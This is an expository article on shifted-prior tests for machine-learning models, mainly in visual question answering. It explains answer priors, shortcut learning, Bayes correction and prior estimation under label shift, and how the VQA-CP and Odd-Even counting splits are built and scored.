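# Testing whether a model withstands a change in answer priors

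## What answer priors are and why tests change them

A shifted-prior test is a test set whose usual answers deliberately differ from those in a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers build such tests to find out whether a model works out its answers from the evidence or just gives the answers that were most often right in training. The best-known examples come from visual question answering, where the evidence is a picture.

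In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced one of the most widely used datasets for the task in *VQA*. It has 204,721 photographs, with about three questions per photograph and answers from ten different people to each question. Since 89% of the answers are a single word, a model does not have to compose a sentence. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues trained their model to choose from the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered about 83% of all the answers people gave. Teney and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most researchers have since done much the same. An answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if one did.

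The opening words of a question narrow down the answer a good deal. Researchers therefore group questions into types, usually by their first words ("what sport is", "how many", "what color is the"). The answer prior, written P(answer | question type), is how often each answer is correct for a question type before anyone considers the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) calculated some of these priors for VQA v1, the first version of the dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". On questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 87%.

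Some priors reflect the world. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in the review *Visual Question Answering*, found 73 questions in the dataset that asked what color the trees were, and the majority answer was green for 70 of them. Other priors come from how the data was collected. The question writers could see the photograph, so they asked whether there was a clock tower in the picture when there was one. Learning either kind of prior lowers a model's error, and training does not distinguish between them.

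### Why a random split gives credit for guessing

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers hold back the validation set from training and use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set for the end, to measure how well the finished model answers new questions. If they divide the dataset at random, all three parts have nearly the same make-up. The validation and test sets are then in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. Data from a different distribution is out-of-distribution.

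With a random split, if "tennis" is right for 41% of the sport questions in the training set, it will be right for about 41% of them in the test set too. So a program that only stores the most common training answer for each question type keeps its score when it moves from one to the other. Leaving partial marks aside, its expected accuracy is

Σₜ P(t) · maxₐ P(a | t)

where P(t) is the share of questions that belong to type t and P(a | t) is the prior of answer a within that type. The image does not appear anywhere in the sum.

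This can put the wrong model first. Suppose two models answer only sport questions. Model A recognises the sport in 60% of the pictures and gets the rest wrong. Model B recognises it in only 40%, but answers "tennis" whenever it cannot tell. If tennis is the right answer for 41% of the pictures B can't recognise, the same share as elsewhere, B scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.41, or about 65%, and beats A despite recognising fewer pictures. On a test set where "tennis" is right only 5% of the time and both models recognise as many pictures as before, B drops to 43% while A stays at 60%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made this complaint about the field's progress, arguing that with random splits and strong priors, nobody could tell whether a better score came from better use of the image or better memory of the training answers.

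Goyal, Khot and colleagues tried to weaken the priors in VQA v2, their second version of the dataset. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar image for which the same question had a different answer. This helped, as the entropy of the answers within a question type, a measure of how evenly they spread, rose by 56% on average. Among the sports, "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis", and both were less dominant than before. But the workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new image had the same answer as the original.

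Agrawal, Batra and colleagues then measured what was left by training models on the VQA v2 training set and testing them on its validation set. They used the validation set because the answers to the official test questions are not public.

| What the program uses | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 64.42% | 26.95% | 8.76% |
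| The whole question, no image | 43.01% | 67.95% | 30.97% | 27.20% |
| The question and the image, in a simple model | 51.61% | 73.06% | 34.41% | 39.85% |
| The question and the image, in the best model they tried | 59.71% | 77.91% | 37.47% | 51.76% |

A lookup table with one entry per question type scores 32.06% overall and 64.42% on yes/no questions. The next row shows a blind model, which answers from the question alone, without the image. It scores higher than the lookup table because it also uses words after the first few, such as "banana" in "What color is the banana?" Adding the image to the same basic design raises the score from 43% to just under 52%, so the blind model's score is about five sixths of the score with the image. On questions about numbers, the image adds barely three points.

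The yes/no figure depends on both the priors and the marking scheme. If eight people answer "yes" and two answer "no", a program that says "no" still earns two thirds of a mark. Kafle and Kanan calculated that a program that always said "yes" scored 71% on the yes/no questions in VQA v1, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them.

The lookup table exploits what is generally called a shortcut, a statistical regularity that predicts the answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test. As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than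 chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. No test that kept the old layout could have shown this, since both rules give the same answers there. In visual question answering, the first words of the question serve as the shortcut, as position did here.

The problem persists in newer models and datasets. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2". After they gave a video model extra training on 10,000 questions from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning did not depend on the video.

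Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat the average radiologist and every leading image-reading model they compared it with.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio probably overstates the reliance on shortcuts, since it does not subtract the accuracy expected from random guessing among the options. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested six smaller open models on other questions from public benchmarks. Those models got 40–69% right with the image and only 5–9% without it. Because the success rate of guessing varies so much between sets of questions, test builders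 have to measure it for each set. Counting training answers is impossible for models that have learned from vast and mostly unpublished data, so the benchmark in *Seeing is Believing* (2026) finds each model's prior answer by asking it the question without an image.

### Three things that can change between training and test

If a random split cannot show whether a model is looking at its input or guessing, the obvious remedy is a test set that differs from the training set. The two sets can differ in several ways, and the literature uses overlapping names for these differences.

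One kind of answer prior is the overall frequency of each answer, P(answer). Statisticians call a change in this frequency prior probability shift, and the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also lists the names "label shift" and "prevalence shift". Under the strict definition in *Shift Happens* (2021), the labels become more or less common while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. The standard example is a disease that spreads during an epidemic but causes the same symptoms. In question answering, a test set with twice as many sport questions will contain more "tennis" answers overall. But if "tennis" is still right for 41% of the sport questions, the lookup table is as accurate on them as before.

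Goyal, Khot and colleagues pointed out that evening out the overall answer frequencies does not help, because a question's opening words can still predict its answer. In VQA v1, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". If a test had two of the clock questions for every five of the standing questions, "yes" and "no" would be equally common, but someone who read only the opening words could still get 77% right.

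The lookup table loses accuracy when the answer frequencies within a question type, P(answer | question type), change. For example, "tennis" might fall from 41% of the sport questions to 5%, with skiing or baseball taking its place. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how the make-up of data shifts, makes a similar distinction for classifiers in general, between class imbalance, where some labels are more common than others, and spurious correlation, where a label goes with some attribute in training but no longer does in the test. Here the attribute is the way the question begins.

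The images can also change, for example from ordinary photographs to webcam pictures. A model may fail on these because it cannot make out the objects, whatever it has learned about answers, so a low score would be little evidence of guessing. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases when it sorts existing test sets for visual question answering. It puts sets made by erasing objects from photographs under image shifts, reworded questions in a separate category, and VQA-CP, the best-known shifted-prior test, under answer shifts.

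A shifted-prior test changes how often each answer occurs within a question type, P(answer | question type), whether or not the overall answer frequencies also change. It takes its images from the same source as the training data, but changing the answers still changes the images somewhat. A test with more "skiing" answers needs more pictures of ski slopes, so the images paired with sport questions will look different on average even if they all come from the same collection. Ideally, the kind of picture that goes with a given answer to a given type of question stays the same.

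### The difficulty with validation

Changing the priors makes it hard to choose among versions of a model before the test, a problem that random splits do not have. Of the two imaginary models above, a validation set that resembles the training data, with "tennis" right 41% of the time, will favour model B, which collapses on the test. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), which studies the same problem in biology, states that validation remains useful under a shift only if it ranks the models in roughly the same order as the test does, however much harder the test may be. A validation set with the test's own priors would favour A, but it would also reveal that "tennis" had become rare, and the test was supposed to simulate a situation in which nobody knows the new priors. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani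 and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this second selection method an oracle and does not accept it as valid for benchmarking. Teney and colleagues found that almost all the methods published for VQA-CP had used the test set itself to choose the model.

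## How much accuracy a good model should lose when priors change

A model that makes the best possible use of its images can still lose a lot of accuracy on a shifted-prior test if it cannot get enough information from them. A large drop therefore does not prove that the model was guessing. To judge a drop, an evaluator first has to know how large a drop to expect from a good model.

### A detector that is right 80% of the time

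Suppose every question in a dataset begins "Is there a dog", and "yes" is correct for 10% of the training questions. The model has a detector that outputs "yes" or "no" for each image. The detector is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct.

Out of 1,000 training questions, 100 have the answer "yes", and the detector outputs "yes" for 80 of them. It also outputs "yes" for 180 of the 900 questions whose answer is "no". So only 80 of its 260 "yes" outputs, or 31%, are correct. Since "no" is more likely to be correct even when the detector outputs "yes", the best policy is to answer "no" every time. That policy scores 90% on the training questions, while following the detector would score 80%.

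On a test where "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, always answering "no" scores 10%. A blind model that had learned to answer "no" would get the same two scores, even though it has no detector.

A detector that is right 95% of the time outputs "yes" for 95 of the 100 "yes" questions and for 45 of the others, so its "yes" is right 68% of the time (95 out of 140). The best policy is now to follow the detector, and accuracy stays at 95% on both sets.

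| Detector | Policy | Training (10% "yes") | Test (90% "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always "no", the best policy for the training priors | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | Follow the detector | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | Always "yes", the best policy for the test priors | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | Follow the detector, the best policy for both | 95% | 95% |

The switch between policies is abrupt. When a detector is equally accurate on both answers, following it beats always giving the more common answer only if its accuracy is higher than that answer's share, which is 90% here. A model with a 91% detector therefore keeps its 91% on the test, while a model with an 89% detector always gives the common answer and falls to 10%. Real models are surer of some images than of others, so their accuracy falls more gradually, but it still depends on both what they can detect and their threshold, which is how much evidence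 they need before giving the rarer answer.

### Correcting a prediction for new priors

Bayes' rule shows how far the threshold should move. Write x for the image and y for the answer, and take one question type at a time. In the training set and the test set,

p_train(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p_train(y)

p_test(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p_test(y)

Here p(x | y) is the probability of the image given the answer, and ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every answer". Dividing the second line by the first removes p(x | y) and leaves

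p_test(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) · p_test(y) / p_train(y)

An evaluator can correct for the new priors without retraining the model by multiplying its probability for each answer by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example above, the ratio is 9 for "yes" and 1/9 for "no". When the 80% detector outputs "yes", the correction raises the probability of "yes" from 31% to 97%. When it outputs "no", the probability of "yes" still rises from 3% to 69%. The corrected model therefore answers "yes" to everything and scores 90% on the test.

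The derivation assumes that p(x | y) is the same in both sets. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that this requires choosing the training examples by label alone. A change in priors that leaves p(x | y) unchanged is label shift in the strict sense given earlier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, contrast it with covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. In a pneumonia outbreak, which is an example of label shift, a larger share of people with a cough have the disease, so a model that keeps p(pneumonia | cough) fixed will miss cases.

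A shifted-prior test can easily break the assumption. Suppose "green" answers to "What color is the" mostly concern trees in training and cars in the test. The pictures then differ even though the question type and answer are the same, so the correction no longer gives the right probabilities.

On three medical datasets, Saerens and colleagues found that correcting for changed priors helped less when the model was already accurate. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then tested them on data where one class made up only 20% of cases. Correcting with the true test priors raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.6% on breast cancer, from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes, and from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders.

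### Measures that separate detection from the threshold

Recall is the share of questions with a given correct answer that the model gets right. If p(x | y) stays the same and the model keeps its decision rule, each answer's recall stays the same too. Accuracy on the test is then

Σ p_test(y) · recall(y), summed over all answers y

An evaluator can therefore measure recall on in-distribution data and predict the drop in accuracy before running the test. The imaginary model from the previous section answers "tennis" whenever it cannot recognise the sport. Its recall is 100% for tennis and 40% for every other sport, so the formula gives the same accuracies as before, 65% and 43%. If the model scored 30% on the real test instead of 43%, the extra 13-point loss would have to come from something besides the priors, such as unfamiliar pictures. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*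 (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that under label shift accuracy can never fall below the lowest recall of any answer, which is zero for a model that always answers "no".

A model can raise its recall on any one answer by giving that answer more often, so recalls are only informative as a set. With a thousand possible answers, the full list is hard to read, and many of the recalls are computed from only a few questions.

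Balanced accuracy is the average of each answer's recall, so every answer counts equally however common it is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that it can reverse a ranking based on plain accuracy. They compared two automatic judges that flag rule-breaking responses from language models, on a set where 8.3% of the responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, and the higher F1 score, another common measure that changes with the priors. But A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

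Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, which suits their purpose of comparing violation rates between models. But B is the better choice for someone who wants the fewest mistakes on this set. Given the two judges' recalls, B makes fewer mistakes when violations are below about 27% of responses, and A makes fewer above that. Balanced accuracy is accuracy at the prior where all answers are equally common.

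Changing the measure can also shrink a gap between models without reversing it. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to decide whether statements in propositional logic were true. In one part of their data, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14.3% of the test statements were. Models that answered directly got 34.8% right on the test, and models that wrote out a proof first got 76.4%. The proof-writing models led by more than 41 points in accuracy, but by only 7 to 11 points in balanced accuracy. The direct models recognised 91% of the true statements but only 27% of the false ones, so they leaned heavily towards answering "true", the usual answer in training.

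These figures have two weaknesses. The test statements needed longer proofs than the training statements, so proof length changed along with the priors. Each evaluation also used 100 statements, only about 14 of them true, so the recall for "true" was noisy, with a standard deviation of about 20 points between training runs. That recall makes up half of balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. The model that has the 80% detector but always answers "no" has a recall of 100% for "no" and 0% for "yes", so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a blind model's. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs the model's probabilities, not just its answers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses these probabilities to plot the share of "yes" questions answered correctly against the share of "no" questions wrongly answered "yes", at every possible threshold.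 The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher probability of "yes" than a random "no" question, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detector, always answers "no" | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% detector, follows it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blind, always answers "no" | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

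Only the AUC separates the first row from the last, because it ignores the threshold. A model with a high AUC may therefore still give a useless answer to every question. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the AUC also ignores calibration, meaning whether events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They tested a standard score for predicting deaths in hospital. The score had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were badly calibrated, and at equal death rates it was less accurate for them than for white patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the public data held too few patients to generalise from.

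An evaluator can also plot accuracy against the test prior, from 0% "yes" to 100%. If the model keeps its decision rule, the plot is a straight line from its recall on "no" questions to its recall on "yes" questions. Always answering "no" gives a line that falls from 100% to 0%, while following the 80% detector gives a flat line at 80%. Alternatively, the evaluator can apply the Bayes correction at each prior, as Flores and colleagues do. The curve for the 80% detector then starts at 100%, falls to 80% when a fifth of the answers are "yes", stays there until four fifths are, and climbs back to 100%. This curve shows the accuracy the model could reach if it were given the priors, so it doesn't show how badly the model may do without them. Reweighting old questions also cannot show what happens when the pictures change. Reducing a curve to one number requires choosing which priors to count.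 Flores and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible priors and average the curve over that range.

### Estimating the test priors from unlabelled data

The Bayes correction needs p_test(y), which a model's user usually does not know. Under label shift, though, the user can estimate it from the model's outputs on the test questions, without knowing the correct answers.

One method uses the detector's known error rates. If the 80% detector outputs "yes" for 74% of the test questions, some of those are false alarms. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) gives the formula for two answers, and that paper reports that the estimates are good under label shift:

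true share of "yes" = (share of "yes" outputs − false alarm rate) / (recall for "yes" − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90, the correct prior. With more than two possible answers, it becomes a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer when each answer is correct. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true prior as the data grow, even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. Their proof assumes label shift, that every answer in the test also occurs in training, and that the equations have a unique solution. A model that always answers "no" fails the last condition because its recall for "yes" and its false alarm rate are both zero, though its probabilities may still be usable for estimating the prior.

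Saerens and colleagues proposed an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm that works with probabilities from the start. It takes the training priors as its first estimate, then repeats two steps. The first step applies the Bayes correction to every test question using the current estimate, and the second averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. In the detector example, the estimated share of "yes" rises from 10% to 23%, 43%, 59% and 70% in the first four rounds and settles at 90%.

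Saerens and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it at nine different priors. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Although both estimates were too high, correcting with them raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, compared with 94.0% with the true priors. When the priors had not changed, correcting anyway lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first testing statistically whether the priors have changed.

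Later work has mostly refined EM, which needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) showed that a common way of calibrating neural networks leaves a systematic bias in the average prediction. According to Zhang and colleagues, EM with that bias removed has consistently beaten the confusion-matrix methods. Their own method starts with the model's most confident predictions, then updates the priors one question at a time. It needs a weaker form of calibration than EM and beat it on two standard sets of small images. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts EM to predictions that arrive one after another. For models that handle images and text together, *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists correcting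 the class priors among the current ways to adapt a model during use.

A shifted-prior test changes the answer priors within each question type, so one overall estimate of the priors is not enough. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and Murphy, 2022) presents a version of EM that estimates how often each combination of a label and another attribute occurs. With question type as the attribute, it would estimate separate priors for each type. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and Sun and colleagues warn that a large number can cause problems for the estimate.

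All of these methods can fail if anything besides the priors has changed. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) observes that most reports on the confusion-matrix method come from controlled experiments in which the researchers changed only the priors. Good results in those experiments are weak evidence that the method will work on a test whose pictures also differ.

### Whether estimating the priors is an unfair advantage

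A method that uses the whole unlabelled test set before answering has information that other methods lack. In the detector example, this information raises the score from 10% to 90% without any change to the detector. A leaderboard that mixed both kinds of method would mostly show which ones had access to the test priors.

This problem has already come up in few-shot learning, where a model learns new classes from a few examples each. Some methods classify all the test images of a task together, and the usual benchmarks contain exactly the same number of images from each class. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, showed that the two best methods had this balance built into them. With class proportions drawn at random, one of the two lost 18 to 20 points on every benchmark in five-class tasks, and some methods fell behind simpler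 ones that classify each image separately. Similarly, *Iterative label cleaning for transductive and semi-supervised few-shot learning* (2020) found that balancing the predictions on unbalanced tasks helped a lot if the true proportions were known and did harm otherwise.

These methods assume the test priors, whereas EM and the confusion matrix estimate them from the test set. Estimating them is legitimate if the eventual user will also have a large batch of questions with stable priors, as a hospital processing a month of X-rays does, but not if the user will ask one question about one photograph. A fair test of whether models use their images would either report methods that use the test set separately or give every model the same correction, so that the remaining differences come from detection.

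### Testing over many priors instead of one

Researchers who study quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in unlabelled data, usually test their methods with the artificial prevalence protocol. They draw many test sets with different class proportions from one pool of labelled data and run every method on all of them, rather than relying on a single shifted test set. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a full version that also varies the training proportions over a grid. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) draws ten test sets at each proportion, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

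The same protocol would work for question answering. Within each question type, an evaluator could draw test sets in which "yes" is correct for 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the questions. A grid of proportions like this becomes impractical when there are many possible answers, but the evaluator could do as Veilleux and colleagues do and draw the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. One parameter controls how uneven the shares tend to be.

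A method can do well on a single shifted test because its threshold happens to suit that test's priors. Testing over a grid of many priors averages out this kind of luck, and a model that always prefers one answer can be identified by the slope of its accuracy across those priors. However, the grid weights all priors equally, including some that would never occur in practice. The pool also has to contain enough questions with rare answers, or the same few will appear in every test set.

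### Is it a fault to use a prior?

On one view, a model is not at fault for relying on the prior. Saerens and colleagues start from the standard result that the best decision depends on the priors as well as the evidence. If a photograph is too dark to show a tree's color, for instance, "green" is a sensible answer. In the training conditions of the example, a model that ignored the prior and followed its 80% detector would make twice as many mistakes as one that always answered "no".

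The other view is that the prior may not last. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the true figure is probably higher, because the August prior still biases the model against predicting pneumonia in doubtful cases. It therefore tends to miss sick patients, and there are more of them in January.

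Which view is right depends on how stable the priors are. A designer who cannot tell can cautiously use the min-max rule, which is to act as if the least favorable priors held. Saerens and colleagues mention it as an alternative to estimating the new priors. In the 80% detector example, the rule means following the detector, which gives 80% accuracy under any priors. That is 10 points lower in training than relying on the training priors, but 70 points higher on the test.

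The case for using priors assumes that the model has already got all it can from the image, but training may not achieve that. If always answering "no" scores 90%, a mediocre detector adds little to the score, and the model may never develop a good one. In visual question answering, the correct answers come from people who saw the same photographs, so the photographs usually contain enough evidence for a person to answer. Relying on the prior for most of these questions may be the best strategy for a model with a poor detector, but the poor detector is still a fault.

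## Dividing a dataset so that training and test answers differ

The easiest way to build a shifted-prior test is to take a dataset that already has correct answers and divide it differently. Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP ("changing priors") this way from VQA v1 and VQA v2. They put all questions with the same type and answer in either the training set or the test set, so the usual training answers to a type of question are never correct in the test. A later scheme for counting questions removes only a chosen percentage of some answers from each set, so the builder can control how far the priors shift.

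### How the VQA-CP algorithm works

1. Merge the labelled data. Agrawal and colleagues pooled the official training and validation sets.
2. Group the questions by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group.
3. Go through the groups one at a time and put each into the test set, unless it is already in the training set. After each addition, list the words that occur in the test groups (in the question type or the answer) but not yet in any training group. Then find the unassigned group that contains the most words from this list, and put it into the training set.
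4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the questions. All remaining groups go into the training set.

Suppose a dataset has only one question type, "What sport is", and 100 questions. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41 of them, "baseball" to 22, "skiing" to 18, "surfing" to 11 and "soccer" to 8. The algorithm happens to start with baseball and puts its 22 questions into the test set. The words "sport" and "baseball" are now in the test set but not in training. All four remaining groups contain "sport" and none contains "baseball", so they tie. Suppose tennis goes into training. Surfing then goes into the test set, bringing it to 33 questions. No remaining group contains "baseball" or "surfing", so the next choice is arbitrary, and skiing goes into training. The test set now has its third of the questions, so the algorithm stops and soccer joins the training set.

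| Answer | Training questions | Share of training | Test questions | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 41 | 61% | 0 | 0% |
| Skiing | 18 | 27% | 0 | 0% |
| Soccer | 8 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| Baseball | 0 | 0% | 22 | 67% |
| Surfing | 0 | 0% | 11 | 33% |

A program that always answers "tennis" scores 61% on questions like those in training and 0% on the test. The split depends a good deal on the order in which the algorithm takes the groups. If it had started with the tennis group, the test set would have immediately exceeded its one-third share and contained only tennis questions.

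In this example, "surfing" never appears as an answer in the training set. In the full dataset, another question type can supply it. If "surfing" also answers "What is the man doing?", that group contains a word missing from the training set, so step 3 favours the group for training. The model then has to apply what it learned about surfing from one kind of question to another.

VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Excluding words like "is" and "the", 99.01% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. The 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers, so a model that can only choose among those 1,000 will get the remaining 4% or so wrong however well it interprets the image. The most common answer to sport questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

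### The first results

The lookup table of most common training answers scores 8.76% on VQA-CP v2, rather than the expected zero, because minority answers can earn partial marks. Anyone who builds a similar split can test the same kind of table on it, since a much higher score would suggest a mistake in the grouping.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested several models of the time. Neural Module Networks (NMN) builds a network from small components based on the question's structure. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) uses the question to find relevant parts of the image in multiple passes. Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) had won the 2016 VQA competition.

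| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.3 |
| Blind model | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.1 |
| Simple model with the image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.9 |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.2 |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.1 |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.4 |

The two training sets are almost the same size, so a shortage of training data does not explain these drops. MCB lost 37 points on yes/no questions and 26 on number questions, but only 11 on the rest. On number questions it scored 11.96%, barely above the lookup table's 11.70%. Some of the drop may have causes other than guessing, however. The previous section showed that even a model that makes the best use of its evidence can lose accuracy when priors change, and these models also had no training examples of the test answers for these question types.

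SAN was 0.4 points ahead of NMN on VQA v2, but NMN was 2.5 points ahead on VQA-CP v2. Differences this small could come from the particular split. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, includes rankings that depend on the split in its list of general concerns.

Agrawal and colleagues did check for this, but with a different pair of models. They made three more splits of v2 with other random seeds and compared SAN with their own model, GVQA, on all four. GVQA builds on SAN but separates recognizing what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question needs.

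| Split | SAN | GVQA | GVQA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.96% | 31.30% | 6.3 |
| Second | 26.07% | 32.40% | 6.3 |
| Third | 22.69% | 33.78% | 11.1 |
| Fourth | 24.19% | 28.99% | 4.8 |

GVQA won every time, by an average of 7.14 points (standard error 1.36). But its lead ranged from under 5 points to over 11, so a single split gives only a rough idea of how much better one model is than another. NMN's lead over SAN is less secure because Agrawal and colleagues did not run NMN on the extra splits, though NMN also led by 2.8 points on VQA-CP v1.

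These are old models, and scores soon rose. In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) reported that LXMERT, a model pre-trained on images and text, scored 46.23% on VQA-CP v2 and 74.16% on VQA v2. They raised the VQA-CP score to 59.69% by adding training examples in which a small change to the image or question changes the answer, and to 69.52% by also changing the model's design and training objective. Some other methods scored well by exploiting how the split was made.

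Applying the algorithm to another dataset does not always make the test harder. *MedCFVQA* (Ye, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and RadVQA. On SLAKE, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 33.7%, and from 100% to zero on questions about the plane of a scan. On RadVQA, the same kind of model rose from 56.3% to 73.5%. Ye and colleagues do not explain the rise. Re-splitting changes the test questions as well as the priors, so the new test may just have easier questions. To find out, a builder could train a second model on data that has the test's priors but none of its questions, and run both models on the same test.

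### A graded split for counting questions

Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Statistical Shortcuts for Open-ended Visual Counting*, wanted to know whether models that answer "how many" questions really count. They used TallyQA, which has about 250,000 training questions. Their Odd-Even-p% scheme removes p% of the questions with even answers from the training set and p% of those with odd answers from the test set. When p is 100, a model trains only on questions with odd answers and is tested only on questions with even ones.

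Dancette and colleagues preferred to remove 90% of the questions with even answers from the training set and 90% of those with odd answers from the test set. This changes the priors a lot but leaves some training examples of every answer. The training set then keeps all 87,289 questions with odd answers but only 13,707 of the 137,102 with even answers. The test set keeps all 15,451 questions with even answers and 2,328 of the 23,138 with odd answers. They took their validation set from the training images and removed 90% of its questions with even answers, so it has the same priors as the training set.

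They compared two main models. RCN, the leading counting model at the time, treats each number as a separate category, without encoding that 2 lies between 1 and 3. Their own Spatial Counting Network (SCN) gives each region of the image a score between 0 and 1, adds up the scores and rounds the total. The simple test questions require only detecting objects, while the complex ones also involve attributes or relations, such as counting only the cats under a table.

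| Model, at the 90% setting | Validation | Simple test | Complex test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 53.78% | 13.14% | 28.97% |
| RCN | 69.53% | 30.64% | 26.69% |
| RCN, changed to output a number | 61.41% | 37.25% | 28.55% |
| SCN | 54.78% | 48.22% | 32.54% |
| Random guesses at the test frequencies | 10.37% | 31.34% | 29.95% |

RCN beats SCN by almost 15 points on validation and loses to it by more than 17 on the simple test. The last row shows the scores of a program that ignores both the image and the question and draws its answers at random according to the test's own frequencies. This program does slightly better than RCN on both tests. SCN beats it easily on simple questions but by less than 3 points on complex ones.

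More than a third of SCN's lead on simple questions disappears when RCN also outputs a number instead of a category. Dancette and colleagues consider numeric output a sensible way to build a counter because it lets a model give answers that were rare in training. But a model trained to minimize squared error also tends to give an average when it is unsure, such as 2 when the answer could be 1 or 3. On a test where most answers are even, this could raise the score without the model detecting objects any better.

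Some separate evidence suggests that SCN counts the right objects. Dancette and colleagues trained it on the original TallyQA data and checked where its scores fell in the image. About 51% of the total score fell on the objects to be counted, compared with 27% for an older model called Counter. They could not check RCN this way because it does not assign its count to regions.

### Whole groups or percentages

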